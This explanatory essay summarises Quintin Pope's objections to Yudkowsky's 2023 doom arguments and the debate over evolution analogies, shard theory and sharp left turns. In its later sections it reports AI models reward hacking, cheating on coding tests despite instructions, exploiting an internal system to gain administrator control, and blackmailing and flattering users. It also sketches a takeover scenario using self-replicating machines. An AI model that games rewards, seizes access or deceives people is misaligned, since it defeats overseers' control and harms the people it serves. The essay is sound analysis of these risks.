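# Quintin Pope's objections to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 Bankless interview

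## What was Pope answering, and how did Yudkowsky respond?

*My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* is a long essay that Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, posted on the discussion site LessWrong on 21 March 2023. Alignment means getting an AI system to have the goals and behaviour its makers intend. A month earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued on the Bankless podcast that nobody knows how to align an AI more capable than humanity, that somebody will build one anyway, and that everyone will then die. Pope answered him claim by claim and put the chance of doom at about 5%.

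Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay warning readers not to defer to him too much, names him and Nick Bostrom as the people most responsible for developing and popularising concern about AI risk. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject his conclusions but call him the central figure of the AI safety community, and treat his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as the closest thing to a canonical case for doom. Pope was much less prominent. He had worked on how values form in SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and later wrote for the blog AI Optimists.

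### How a language model is made

Much of the dispute is about what training does to language models such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, and a very large collection of numbers, called weights, determines what it computes from any given input. Engineers write training code that specifies how the parts of the network connect and how to score its output. The code then finds the weights by trial and correction, rather than anyone writing them by hand.

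Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The code feeds the network a passage of text, and the network assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. The code then computes an error, called the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

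Gradient descent is the method that brings the loss down. For each weight, the code calculates a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. It then moves every weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

The code repeats this over a huge amount of text. Yudkowsky talks about “hill-climbing”, a broader class of methods that improve a score in small steps, and he includes natural selection among them.

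A network that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives, whether or not the continuation is helpful. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training adjusts the language model so that the second network rates its answers highly. Running the finished model to answer a user is called inference, and it normally doesn't change the weights.

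The training code scores the network's outputs on training examples and changes the weights accordingly. Nobody writes a goal into the network. This leaves open how the network will behave on very different inputs and whether anything inside it counts as a goal, and Pope and Yudkowsky disagree on both questions.

### The argument on the podcast

Bankless, a cryptocurrency show, released *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* on 20 February 2023. The episode runs for an hour and 38 minutes. The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, had planned to move from ChatGPT to how AI bears on crypto, but dropped the plan when they heard what Yudkowsky expected. Adams said he came away wanting to refute some of it but did not know enough to disagree, so listeners heard Yudkowsky's case without a technical reply.

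Yudkowsky began by saying that he thought ChatGPT was too weak to do serious harm. He was worried about the money flowing into the field, because he expected some of it to end up accomplishing something. He defined a superintelligence as a system that beats any human, and human civilisation as a whole, at every cognitive task. He thought the most likely way to get one was for a laboratory to build an AI good enough to write the next AI, after which the improvements would compound.

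To explain why such a system might not be friendly, Yudkowsky pictured the set of all possible minds as a giant sphere, with every human in one tiny corner. Kind and trustworthy minds exist somewhere in the sphere, he said, but nobody knows how to pick one out. His example was a task that involved no subtle moral questions: copying a strawberry, identical down to the cells, without destroying the world as a side effect. Only an AI that could invent new technology could do this, and he thought nobody was able to align an AI that powerful even to such a simple task.

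Yudkowsky's main evidence was that natural selection optimised humans only for passing on their genes, yet produced people who use condoms. He said that no law of mathematics or physics guarantees that hill-climbing on a simple criterion yields a mind that wants that criterion. Gradient descent can make a system behave as desired on the kinds of input it was trained on, but he expected strange results on other kinds.

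Yudkowsky argued that an AI with strange goals would not need to hate people to kill them, because they are “made of atoms that it can use for something else”. He compared his forecast with predicting that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, will win a game without knowing which moves it will make. In one scenario he sketched, the AI emails orders to laboratories that make proteins and pays someone to mix what arrives in the post. This produces microscopic machines that multiply on sunlight and air until everybody drops dead in the same second. He added that a smarter AI might think of a better method.

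The last part of Yudkowsky's argument was that people won't have time to learn alignment by trial and error. New sciences, he said, usually start with optimists who learn from failure why their problem is hard. Given fifty years and unlimited retries, people would learn to align AI the same way, but he argued that the first bad failure would kill everyone. He thought that those who knew his arguments and still disagreed lacked the security mindset, a habit from computer security of assuming that a system will fail and looking for how. Asked what a good outcome would look like, he replied, “It looks like me being wrong.” He saw little prospect of a worldwide ban.

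The argument depends most on the claim about training. If gradient descent reliably gave an AI something close to the intended goals, it would hardly matter how many unfriendly minds are possible in principle, or what use a hostile one might have for human atoms. Pope devoted the longest part of his post to this claim.

### What Pope set out to do

Pope had noticed people rejecting Yudkowsky's conclusion without addressing his specific arguments. He borrowed an explanation from the economist Robin Hanson: small groups with counterintuitive beliefs develop their own jargon, and outsiders do not bother to learn it, so they attack the belief's general plausibility instead. Pope presented himself as an "alignment insider" who could answer the arguments themselves. His post follows the order of the interview, quoting a passage and then objecting to it, from whether current methods will lead to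 general AI to whether experts prove themselves by breaking things. His 5% estimate appears only once, in the introduction, with no calculation behind it. It states his view, but his objections could all be correct without implying that number.

Pope's objections draw on shard theory, a research programme associated with him and Alex Turner. It studies how human values form and how developers might guide a similar process in an AI. The theory starts from reward circuitry, the inborn brain systems that reinforce certain experiences. When a reward arrives, the brain strengthens the thoughts and actions that led up to it. A child who finds company comforting, for example, becomes more likely to seek it. Over the years, many such tendencies, called "shards", build up into an adult's values, each tied to its own circumstances. On this account, reward shapes what a person comes to care about, but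 the person need not care about reward itself.

Pope thinks the process is fairly simple and close in principle to deep learning, the training of large neural networks. In his account, the brain learns mostly by predicting sensory input, with a smaller amount of reinforcement to steer it, much as a language model goes through pretraining and then RLHF. If he is right, human upbringing is a better guide to AI training than human evolution. Shard theory is a contested hypothesis, but a reader can accept several of Pope's objections without it.

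Pope was explaining why he rejected the arguments that alignment is impossible in the current paradigm, not proposing a new one that would fix the problems Yudkowsky pointed to. On the podcast, Yudkowsky had put his position somewhat differently. He was sure that a way to align AI exists and that people could find it with repeated attempts, but he saw nothing clever to do with present-day networks that would be safe the first time. To answer him fully, an optimist has to show not only that alignment is possible, but that it will probably work before a disaster has taught anyone how it fails.

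They were also considering different AI systems. Yudkowsky doubted that GPT models would themselves end the world, though he allowed that a later version might. Pope was far more confident that current methods would keep producing progress, and he expected new advances to work with existing alignment techniques. The good behaviour of current models therefore matters much more on Pope's view than on Yudkowsky's.

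### The exchange in the comments

Yudkowsky began his first comment with “This is kinda long.” He asked which part of the post was strongest, in case he had time to test one. He also wondered why Pope had answered a simplified, off-the-cuff podcast when more detailed arguments were available.

Pope offered Yudkowsky a choice of two topics to respond to. He thought his strongest passage was the one on whether current AIs improve themselves, where he was “pretty sure you're just wrong”, but he was more interested in a response on evolution. Yudkowsky responded on self-improvement and not on evolution. He said that Pope had “straightforwardly completely misunderstood” him, and that he had meant only that GPT-4 does not get smarter each time someone runs it. “And that's that, I guess,” he added. Pope admitted that this reading had never occurred to him, thanked Yudkowsky, and added the correction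 to the post, along with an argument that the corrected claim was also wrong.

Yudkowsky was blunter about Pope's choice of target. He was surprised that Pope had answered an “unscripted unrehearsed off-the-cuff podcast” for a lay audience, and told him to pick an item from “A List of Lethalities”, Yudkowsky's written catalogue of reasons to expect disaster. Pope had already done so seven months before, in a post called “Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI: inner alignment”. He had quoted item 16, the claim that training an AI hard on an exact objective does not produce one that keeps pursuing that objective in changed surroundings, and argued that evolution is poor evidence for it. Pope said the earlier post had drawn less than 5% as many comments in those seven months as the new one drew in a day.

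This shows that Pope had not avoided Yudkowsky's written work, and it gives a practical reason for criticizing the podcast, since that was where the readers were. One commenter had a less flattering explanation for the comment counts, which was that they largely reflect how much people enjoy picking holes in off-the-cuff talks.

### Did Yudkowsky owe a fuller answer?

Several commenters were angry at Yudkowsky's reply. One called it “enraging” because people in the field often complained that critics did not engage with their ideas, and Pope had done so. Others found it odd that Yudkowsky in particular would object to length. A former donor to his institute, who had mostly agreed with him for years, said they had become slightly less worried about doom as a result. Another commenter argued that anyone who advocates policies that could raise the risk of war has a duty to hear out careful people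 who think those policies are unnecessary. Another, writing at greater length, argued that Pope was addressing the podcast's audience, so Yudkowsky could have stayed silent, which would have been better than a brief dismissal.

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had already engaged with critics at length. For example, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky had published a long transcript of their argument over how abruptly AI will advance, one of a series. The defenders said that no one can answer every criticism, and that asking for the best point is better than ignoring the whole critique. Some critics wished he had asked in private. A defender pointed out that asking publicly was useful because onlookers learn more from a misreading when they know the critic himself chose that passage as his strongest.

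Yudkowsky's defenders are right that he had no general duty to reply, and his request did uncover a misreading of one remark about self-improvement. But that misreading is weak evidence about the quality of Pope's case on evolution, which rests on separate reasoning and was the part Pope most wanted Yudkowsky to examine. One commenter proposed letting a prediction market decide whether the post was worth Yudkowsky's time, and someone opened a market on Manifold about what he would conclude if he engaged with it. Another reader thought Pope's account of mind space would have been a better passage to put forward, but doubted that it contradicted Yudkowsky.

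Roughly fifty comments follow in the thread under Yudkowsky's first one. More than half of them concern his manners, or what a public figure owes his critics. About a dozen deal with alignment, nearly all in a side discussion of whether bringing human preferences into pretraining could make later, more capable systems safe. The comments under Yudkowsky's make up less than a quarter of the whole discussion, and readers elsewhere in it persuaded Pope to add a long section explaining his views on evolution better and to concede that he had overclaimed in a passage about whether people value accurate prediction. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the post also appeared, a reader asked whether Pope would still be optimistic if somebody deliberately rewarded an AI for bad behaviour. In his arguments, Pope mostly assumes that an AI's makers want it to behave well.

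A reviewer on LessWrong wrote that the post had 230 comments by 4 January 2025. The reviewer called it perhaps the largest and most detailed piece of AI risk scepticism of 2023, and had a much lower estimate of the probability of doom after reading it. Readers gave the post 364 points, one of the twenty highest scores of its year.

LessWrong's annual review, in which users vote on older posts after time for reflection, was less favorable. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* lists Pope's post at number 86 on a list numbered from 0 to 213, outside the fifty posts chosen for permanent display. That is still a respectable place among the 6,264 posts written that year, and the 408 voters were hardly neutral, since they belonged to a community that Yudkowsky had founded. They put his call to shut down AI development at number 5. Steven Byrnes's reply to “AI is easy to control”, a later essay by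 Pope and Belrose, is at number 54, well above anything by Pope.

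## Does human evolution show how a trained AI will turn out?

Yudkowsky's evolution analogy starts from inclusive genetic fitness, which means success in passing on one's genes, directly or through relatives. This is the quantity that natural selection favours. The argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection shaped humans by this one criterion for a very long time.
2. Humans did not come to want genetic fitness itself. They want food, sex and company, which used to go along with it.
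3. When their surroundings changed, people's wants came apart from the criterion. They now use condoms and eat ice cream.
4. Gradient descent is like natural selection, since both are forms of hill-climbing.
5. Developers who train an AI on some objective should therefore expect it to want something else, and they may find out what only once its surroundings change.

On the podcast, Yudkowsky said that nothing in the ancestral environment combined as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream. People evolved to want strawberries, honey and cooked gazelle, but ice cream appeals to their taste buds more than any of these.

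One LessWrong commenter doubted that humans have failed by evolution's standard, since there are about 8 billion of them and at most 300,000 chimpanzees. Others replied that birth rates in industrialised countries have fallen below replacement, and that people who cared about spreading their genes would have far more children. Pope agreed that human values have diverged from genetic fitness, but he objected to the fourth step, which likens natural selection to gradient descent.

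### What natural selection and gradient descent change

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope divides every learning system into three levels:

| Level | In a human | In an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for how to learn | Genome | Training code |
| Store of what the system has learned | Connections between brain cells | Weights |
| Use of that store at a given moment | Firing of brain cells | Activations, the numbers that pass through the network |

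The genome specifies the brain's regions, its reward circuitry, and how its cells change with experience. Learning then fills in the connections. Pope accepts that genes build some circuits directly, such as those that regulate the heartbeat, but he thinks people learn nearly everything else during their lives, including their values.

Natural selection acts on the genome, which does not pass on parents' skills or opinions, so a child has to learn them. Gradient descent acts on the weights, which hold an AI's knowledge and habits. Yudkowsky himself once estimated evolution's contribution to the brain at 7.5 megabytes, compared with the terabytes of data a person takes in over a lifetime.

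Pope calls evolution's method bi-level optimization. An outer process shapes a learning process, which then does its own learning. An engineer who worked this way would write training code, let it run on whatever data turned up, look only at the final result and then change a line of the code. It would not be surprising if the finished network had aims the engineer never wanted.

Pope also argues that selection could not make early humans value genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. It could only favour reward circuitry that led people to value things they already had some idea of, such as sweetness or the approval of friends. He thinks it would be an enormous coincidence if that circuitry also made people value genetic fitness once biologists had described it. He compares producing that result through selection to landing a plane at a particular airport by changing only the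 shape of the fuselage at takeoff, without knowing where the airport is.

A language model reads about human values throughout pretraining, so later training can build on a concept the model already has. This is an advantage over evolution, but it doesn't settle how the model will turn out, because an agent can understand a value without holding it, as a swindler understands honesty.

### One learner or two

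Misgeneralization happens when a trained system behaves in a new situation in a way its makers did not intend. Whether people's liking for ice cream is an example depends on what counts as the learner.

Suppose humanity is a single system that evolution trained in an environment with gazelle meat but no ice cream, then deployed in one with ice cream. Its behaviour in training would not have shown how it would behave in deployment. It would be alarming if an AI changed this much after leaving the laboratory.

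Pope thinks ancestral and modern humans are two separate sets of learners. When an ancestral human ate gazelle, their reward circuitry fired, which made them more inclined to seek out gazelle. A modern child starts with much the same circuitry but has learned almost nothing, and eating ice cream makes the child more inclined to seek out ice cream in the same way. Nobody learned to hunt gazelle and then carried those habits into the modern world. Each learner came to like the food that brought it reward, as anyone would expect, so Pope sees no misgeneralization.

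A commenter offered a case that would qualify, in which someone learns from ice cream to enjoy licking cold things and then licks a metal pole in winter. Here a single learner takes a habit from one situation into another where it does harm.

Pope concludes that treating evolution as humanity's training makes AI look less predictable than it is, because two systems that learn from different data usually differ more than one system does when it moves between two settings. He also concludes that the ice cream example differs from most of the scenarios that worry alignment researchers. In those, an AI behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards, whereas a modern child eats ice cream during training. The only lesson he draws from the example is not to reward an AI for bad actions.

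Pope is right about what each person learned, but his account moves the failure to the reward circuitry, which selection tuned for a world of gazelle and honey and which later rewarded something else. AI developers can make the same mistake. One commenter pointed out that when an AI keeps learning in the outside world, its developers have chosen the mechanism that gives out rewards but not the individual rewards, which puts them in the same position as evolution. Another replied that developers could instead log whatever surprised the system, build those events into a simulator and retrain the system there under supervision. This keeps developers in control of the rewards, but the system can't learn while it is in use.

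### Vaniver's reply

In a long reply to Pope, the LessWrong user Vaniver argued that natural selection and a person's lifetime both count as training, and that a language model also has two timescales. In this comparison, the long training that sets the model's weights corresponds to evolutionary history, and the short period in which it reads a prompt and responds corresponds to a human life.

Pope asked why anyone should learn from evolution, which was much stupider than human engineers, had far cruder tools, used bi-level optimization, made tiny tweaks over millions of generations and did not even face the problem at issue. Vaniver answered that most of this applies to language models too. Parts of the training process are much less intelligent than a person, and gradient descent makes tiny tweaks over a huge number of steps. Developers also train models to predict text because this is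 easy to set up, although they want conversation and answers. Vaniver did agree that evolution probably had fewer tools and less foresight than engineers.

Vaniver's other objection was that someone who can communicate only through examples cannot tell a learner which of two rules they mean if both rules give the same answer on every training example, even if the rules give different answers in new cases. For instance, “seek nourishing food” and “seek whatever tastes sweet and fatty” may give the same answer for every food in the ancestral environment but different answers for ice cream. The person choosing the examples may not think of the other rule at all.

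Pope replied that a modern person's training data includes the rewarding experience of eating ice cream, and doesn't include the foods of the ancestral environment. This answers the objection for ice cream but not for AI, because many different rules will fit any set of training examples. For AI, Pope argues that pretraining biases a model towards the rule people are likely to mean. He cites experiments in which models with more pretraining generalised more broadly from a fixed set of examples, while models with less relied on shortcuts and memorisation. This is evidence that more pretraining reduces the problem, but not that it eliminates it.

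The comparison between a prompt and a lifetime is weaker. A newborn has learned almost nothing, but a language model already has everything gradient descent put into its weights before it processes a prompt. Vaniver noticed this reversal and thought it would probably make alignment harder, since facts about the world would be mixed with the system's rewards and design.

Vaniver conceded that, on Pope's assumptions, an AI that does what brings it reward has absorbed its training. The failure would then lie in the choice of reward, and Vaniver expected developers to make such mistakes because they would prefer a simple reward to a correct one. Pope conceded that developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they do not know, and that an AI might behave badly for reasons unlike those in the ice cream case. Neither changed position on evolution itself. A commenter later reported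 that Yudkowsky had called Vaniver's answers “pretty decent”. In a later exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pope maintained that “Evolution analogies are bad.”

### The sharp left turn

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023), published three weeks after Pope's reply to the podcast, addresses a related argument about how fast AI will advance. A sharp left turn is a sudden growth in an AI's abilities across many fields, during which the methods that had kept it aligned stop working. Nate Soares, who described the idea, pointed to human history as evidence. Evolution slowly built brains that learn quickly, and human abilities then quickly surpassed anything that genetic change could have produced. AI training might likewise create something that improves faster than the training can steer it.

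Pope thinks culture explains the jump in human abilities. Suppose a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years. The brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of natural selection. In other animals, on his account, what a brain has learned is lost when the animal dies. If human culture preserves one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it passes on about 120,000 updates' worth per generation, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as the genome. On this view, the jump did not require a sudden improvement in brains, because passing on some of what they learned was enough.

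AI developers waste far less learning than this. They put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result. They train each new model from scratch, but it uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing the old work would add little. If each model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used about a ninth as much as the newest.

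Pope argued that a developer could repeat the human jump for the same reasons only by deliberately building an inner learner, giving it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and letting it run without supervision. Researchers had tried milder versions. One bi-level method used 10 to 40 times more computation on its inner loop, and a later team got about the same performance after removing nearly all of that loop. Pope compared evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps, and argued that other carmakers have nothing to learn when its cars explode.

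Pope did not rule out very fast progress, since AIs might do AI research or seek out new data to train on. But he expected either process to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture and to leave time for experiments.

The post won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Pope's conditions for a repetition were far too demanding. He said an inner process would only need to be strong enough to escape the outer one's control, not billions of times stronger. He also thought that AIs doing AI research would closely resemble humans working out how to teach other humans, which was Pope's own explanation of the jump. He argued that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, everyone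 would find that reassuring about AI, so the actual history must be at least slightly worrying.

Pope's answer depends on a rule of probability:

new odds = old odds × P(human jump, given a general tendency to jump) ÷ P(human jump, given no such tendency)

Soares's argument works only if the last probability is close to zero. Pope puts it close to one because he thinks culture would have caused the jump anyway, which leaves the odds unchanged. He added that the world Mowshowitz had imagined was close to impossible, and that observing it would contradict nearly all of Pope's own models of how such processes gain abilities.

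The reasoning is valid, but it requires near certainty about prehistory. A reader might be only 80% sure that culture would have caused the jump without any general tendency, but certain that a general tendency would have caused it. The jump should then raise that reader's odds of a general tendency by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. So human history is some evidence for a sharp left turn, as Mowshowitz said, but it should change this reader's view only slightly.

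Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, disputed Pope's certainty and called his account of prehistory something between “speculative” and “wrong”. Animals passed on what they learned long before humans did, including through teaching and imitation. About 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which looks like a powerful means of copying a parent. If animals could already pass on so much, Kulveit doubted that a lack of capacity to do so had been holding evolution back.

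He proposed instead that culture started a second evolutionary search, which ran on many brains at once and discovered things like fire and symbolic communication. He imagined a world in which repeating one exact string of 128 bits casts a spell that increases fitness by 50%. A species there might have ample capacity to pass on knowledge but gain nothing from it until somebody found the string. Progress would then be sudden because of that discovery, a cause that Pope's calculation leaves out.

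Commenters replied that imitation without language transmits very little general knowledge, which supports Pope's argument. Kulveit shared Pope's distrust of strong conclusions from human evolution, including conclusions about sudden jumps. He argued that nobody understands what happened well enough to rule out such jumps.

### Ice cream, bear fat and the 2025 book

A reader of Pope's post pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that the ice cream example was wrong. Ice cream is about 20% sugar and 10% fat, while an equal mix of honey and animal fat, both available to early humans, is 41% sugar and 50% fat. Yudkowsky conceded the point.

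He thought the analogy still held and was, if anything, more meaningful. People turned out to prefer a food whose appeal depends on odd details, such as being frozen rather than melted, and he considered this almost impossible to predict by any simple means. The concession changes the argument he made on the podcast. There, ice cream was a stronger dose of what people had evolved to like, and an observer could have predicted its appeal fairly easily. In the new version, even someone who knows what shaped a mind cannot work out what it will like best.

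Yudkowsky and Soares took up this second version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They suggest that aliens studying human evolution would expect people to crave bear fat with honey and salt flakes, as *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025) recounts. The essay's author tried some and found it surprisingly good. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *I ate bear fat with honey and salt flakes*, doubted that ice cream was so hard to foresee. The commenter argued that aliens who thought about mass production for five minutes would expect farm animals rather than bears, and therefore cream, along with sugar from plants.

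Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, summarised the core claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book: knowing how selection or training produced a mind is little help in predicting what it will want in other environments. Peacocks' tails and sex with contraception are further examples. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences are “vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained”.

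Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, answered much as Pope had, that natural selection acts only on the genome and that a human upbringing is a closer parallel to AI training. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too, so in their view “You do get what you train for.” The example is less decisive than they suggest, because the child stays in the culture where they learned that view, and Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is about minds whose circumstances change. A better test would be whether the same person still condemned lending at interest after going into banking.

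They also complained that the theory makes no predictions that present-day systems could refute. Yudkowsky and Soares had cited AI models blackmailing people, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users as signs of “alien drives”. Barnett and colleagues replied that humans do all of these things. One reader thought this was irrelevant, since a superintelligent human with selfish goals would also be dangerous. Another argued that some failures may appear only in very capable systems, so their absence now proves little. That may be so, but the theory then depends mostly on the evolution analogy, which is limited evidence because it is a single case whose mechanism differs from gradient descent in the ways Pope described.

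The two sides also disagree about sudden jumps. The book repeats Yudkowsky's claim from the podcast that engineers will get only one try, while Barnett and colleagues see a long continuum between weak AIs and overwhelmingly powerful ones. Microsoft, for instance, falls in between, since it would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. They expect AIs to spend time in this middle range, where people can still notice problems and fix them.

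### Models that reason before answering

Since Pope and Vaniver's exchange, developers have begun training models to reason at length. Such a model may write pages of working before it answers, trying one approach, finding an error and trying another, while its weights stay fixed. This makes Vaniver's comparison between a prompt and a lifetime more apt than it was in 2023, because a model can now do much more within a single run.

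It does less to revive the argument about goals. Developers use reinforcement learning to train the steps a model works through before answering, and this adjusts the weights that produce those steps. Natural selection cannot directly adjust what a brain has learned. The reward may still be crude, and a developer who scores only the final answer has not checked how the model reached it, but that is a problem with the choice of reward.

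The argument about sudden jumps gains more support. Kulveit suggested explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a fresh chat to see whether the model has retained it. It would not have, which gives it something in common with Pope's animals, whose learning is lost when they die. Giving a model lasting notes, or training its successor on its best work, preserves some of that learning. Pope's calculation suggests that the size of any jump would depend on how much learning was being lost beforehand.

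Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, had similarly argued in 2023 that humans can learn on their own, while language models could not but future ones probably would. Pope replied that learning this way requires a learner to tell its good attempts from its bad ones. He expected such learning to go furthest where answers are easy to check, as in board games and mathematical proof, and much less far in choosing between scientific theories or military strategies.

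## Does training on rewards and human examples give an AI the intended values?

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope drew one lesson for AI developers from the way people come to like ice cream: "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He argued that following this rule would keep AIs from becoming inclined toward bad actions in this way, because a learner that gets no reward for an action does not become more inclined to repeat it. He added that he was not calling this easy.

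One commenter asked whether Pope was just proposing to use "the true reward function", which would assume the problem was already solved. Pope answered that he was not proposing anything. He said that some bad behaviour arises because developers directly train a system to do it, and the rest arises in other ways, such as when a system combines harmless behaviours into a harmful one or relies on a coincidence in its training data. His rule covers only the behaviour that developers directly train.

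Even that is hard to control, because developers rarely see each reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from Yudkowsky's institute, describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score answers higher if they mentioned mischievous creatures, so ChatGPT learned to mention goblins and gremlins. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train newer models, and the habit grew.

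Rogero also describes a case from 2026 that, unlike the goblins, was not harmless. For over two months, OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI did not notice until the system crashed. It patched the holes and continued training, but within days the models had found a new way to use the same system. Nobody at OpenAI decided to reward this behaviour. Pope's rule is sound advice, but a developer can follow it only by detecting a bad action before the model is rewarded for it.

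Another commenter thought a different gap invalidated the whole post. An AI that is never rewarded for a bad action in training may still discover such an action later, in a world quite unlike its training. Whether it then takes that action depends on what training led it to care about.

### Doing and wanting

On the podcast, Yudkowsky guessed that a network trained hard to predict humans might come to like "tiny, little pseudo-things" that meet the definition of a human but are much easier to predict. He called this a very unreliable wild guess. Pope replied that training a network on an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximising that objective. He said that GPT models predict text without wanting to. He compared this to water, which reduces its gravitational energy by flowing downhill but does not dig out lake beds to sink further.

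Pope's evidence was that when a prompt tells a GPT model it can influence which texts go into its future training, the model chooses texts that suit the character the prompt describes. A model that wanted to predict well would choose the texts that are easiest to predict.

A commenter thought "wants to predict text" was ambiguous. It could mean that the model picks a likely next word, which it does. It could also mean that the model steers a whole conversation so that the rest will be easy to predict, which the commenter saw little reason to believe. Pretraining supports the commenter's doubt because the text is already fixed. The network's outputs can't make the next word easier to guess, so gradient descent doesn't strengthen a habit of trying. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model's actions do affect what happens next and how well it scores.

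Pope also compared GPT models to people. He argued that the human brain constantly trains on predicting what the eyes will see, but nobody thinks "I should just sit in a dark room" to make the predictions more accurate. A reader objected that something like this does happen. The reader remembered being very bothered by all the conversations around them in a history class, and wishing there were fewer so they could get a better grip on things.

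After comments from Nate Showell and Daniel Filan, Pope conceded that he had overclaimed. The brain computes reward partly from measures of its own activity, some of which may track how predictable the surroundings are. People also learn continuously, and the brain imperfectly identifies what caused a reward, so a person who often experiences something unpleasant after confusing scenes may come to dislike confusion for its own sake. Pope still thought it rare for anyone to care much about their long-run visual accuracy.

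The retraction is small, but it matters for AI. Under the revised view, a learner can come to value something merely because it regularly accompanies reward. In reinforcement learning, the grader's approval always accompanies reward, so an AI could come to value that approval.

### Hibbard's happy machines

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed a way to align superintelligent machines. Developers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability into more capable machines as an inborn emotion, so that human happiness reinforced whatever those machines had been doing. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would pursue something worthless instead, such as filling the universe with "tiny molecular smiley-faces".

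Pope doubted that Hibbard's plan would work, but he did not think Yudkowsky had refuted it. Yudkowsky's objection assumes that a powerful learner ends up trying to maximize its reward function's output. If shard theory is right and reward instead strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, the learner's values depend on which rewards it actually receives, what it was thinking before each one, and which habits of thought accompanied success. A machine rewarded for comforting people might come to value comforting people and have no interest in microscopic smiles.

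The plan resembles RLHF, which also relies on a learned reward, so ChatGPT's goblins are a fair small-scale test of it. They look like a habit that reward strengthened, as Pope would expect, and ChatGPT did not search for the strangest text that would get a top rating. But nobody wanted the habit, and it came from a quirk in the learned reward. Pope's account therefore gives a reason to doubt the smiley-face outcome, but no added reason to expect the intended values.

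Another critic of Yudkowsky unintentionally strengthened this point by arguing that human values are a failure to align people with their own reward circuitry, and that this has happened billions of times. That is good evidence that reward need not become the goal. It also means that a developer who gets the reward exactly right could still produce an AI that cares about something else.

### The strawberry problem

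Yudkowsky's test of alignment on the podcast was to have an AI copy a strawberry down to the cells without destroying the world. Pope objected that nobody could raise a child to care only about duplicating one strawberry, so the test requires a method unlike the only one known to produce human values. He added that the test assumes a good alignment technique should work equally well for every goal. In deep learning, he argued, how easily developers can instil a tendency depends roughly on how many examples of it they have. They have almost no examples of people copying strawberries, but a great many of people following instructions, helping one another and supervising AI systems.

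Pope would train an AI on broad aims, such as following instructions, doing science and not disrupting things, and then have people supervise it through the many steps of research needed for Yudkowsky's example task of duplicating a strawberry. He saw an advantage in some goals being harder to train than others, since a technique that worked for any goal would also make it easy to build an AI obsessed with making paperclips.

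A commenter replied that the strawberry was only a clear example of a task that needs new science. The commenter argued that a company can build customer-service bots without solving this kind of problem, but someone who wants an AI to stop others from deploying dangerous AIs has to solve it, and there are few examples of people doing that either. The dispute is then about whether an AI's good behaviour extends beyond the examples it was trained on. Another commenter agreed with Pope that nobody knows how to set an AI's goals with "surgical precision", but considered this a serious loss and thought it worth looking for a way to do so.

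The commenter who raised new science also asked whether training that keeps a chatbot polite would stop a biology AI from accidentally killing patients. Pope said it would if developers applied RLHF to the biological designs themselves. If they applied it only to the AI's language, the result would depend on how well the AI connected its language to its designs. He argued that training the AI's written plans also constrains its designs if the plans describe them accurately. If the plans are inaccurate, the AI cannot use written planning to do better biology, which limits the danger. This argument requires the written plan to actually guide the action, and later experiments have cast doubt on that.

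The human examples are also flawed. One commenter argued that people refrain from stealing mostly because their society enforces the norm, and that they often treat farm animals and weaker countries badly. An AI that copied human conduct perfectly might treat humans as humans treat weaker groups. Human writing also contains many objections to such treatment, and an AI could learn from those instead. In that case, the number of examples alone would not determine which values it learns.

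### What happens when training rewards cheating

Researchers can now test parts of this dispute by breaking Pope's rule. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a method the developers did not intend, such as making a program's tests report success without solving the problem. Knowing what the developers want does not prevent it. In one 2025 test by the evaluator METR, which Rogero reproduces, a model reward hacked in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" did not change the rate, and asking the model to use methods the task's designer likely intended raised it to 95%.

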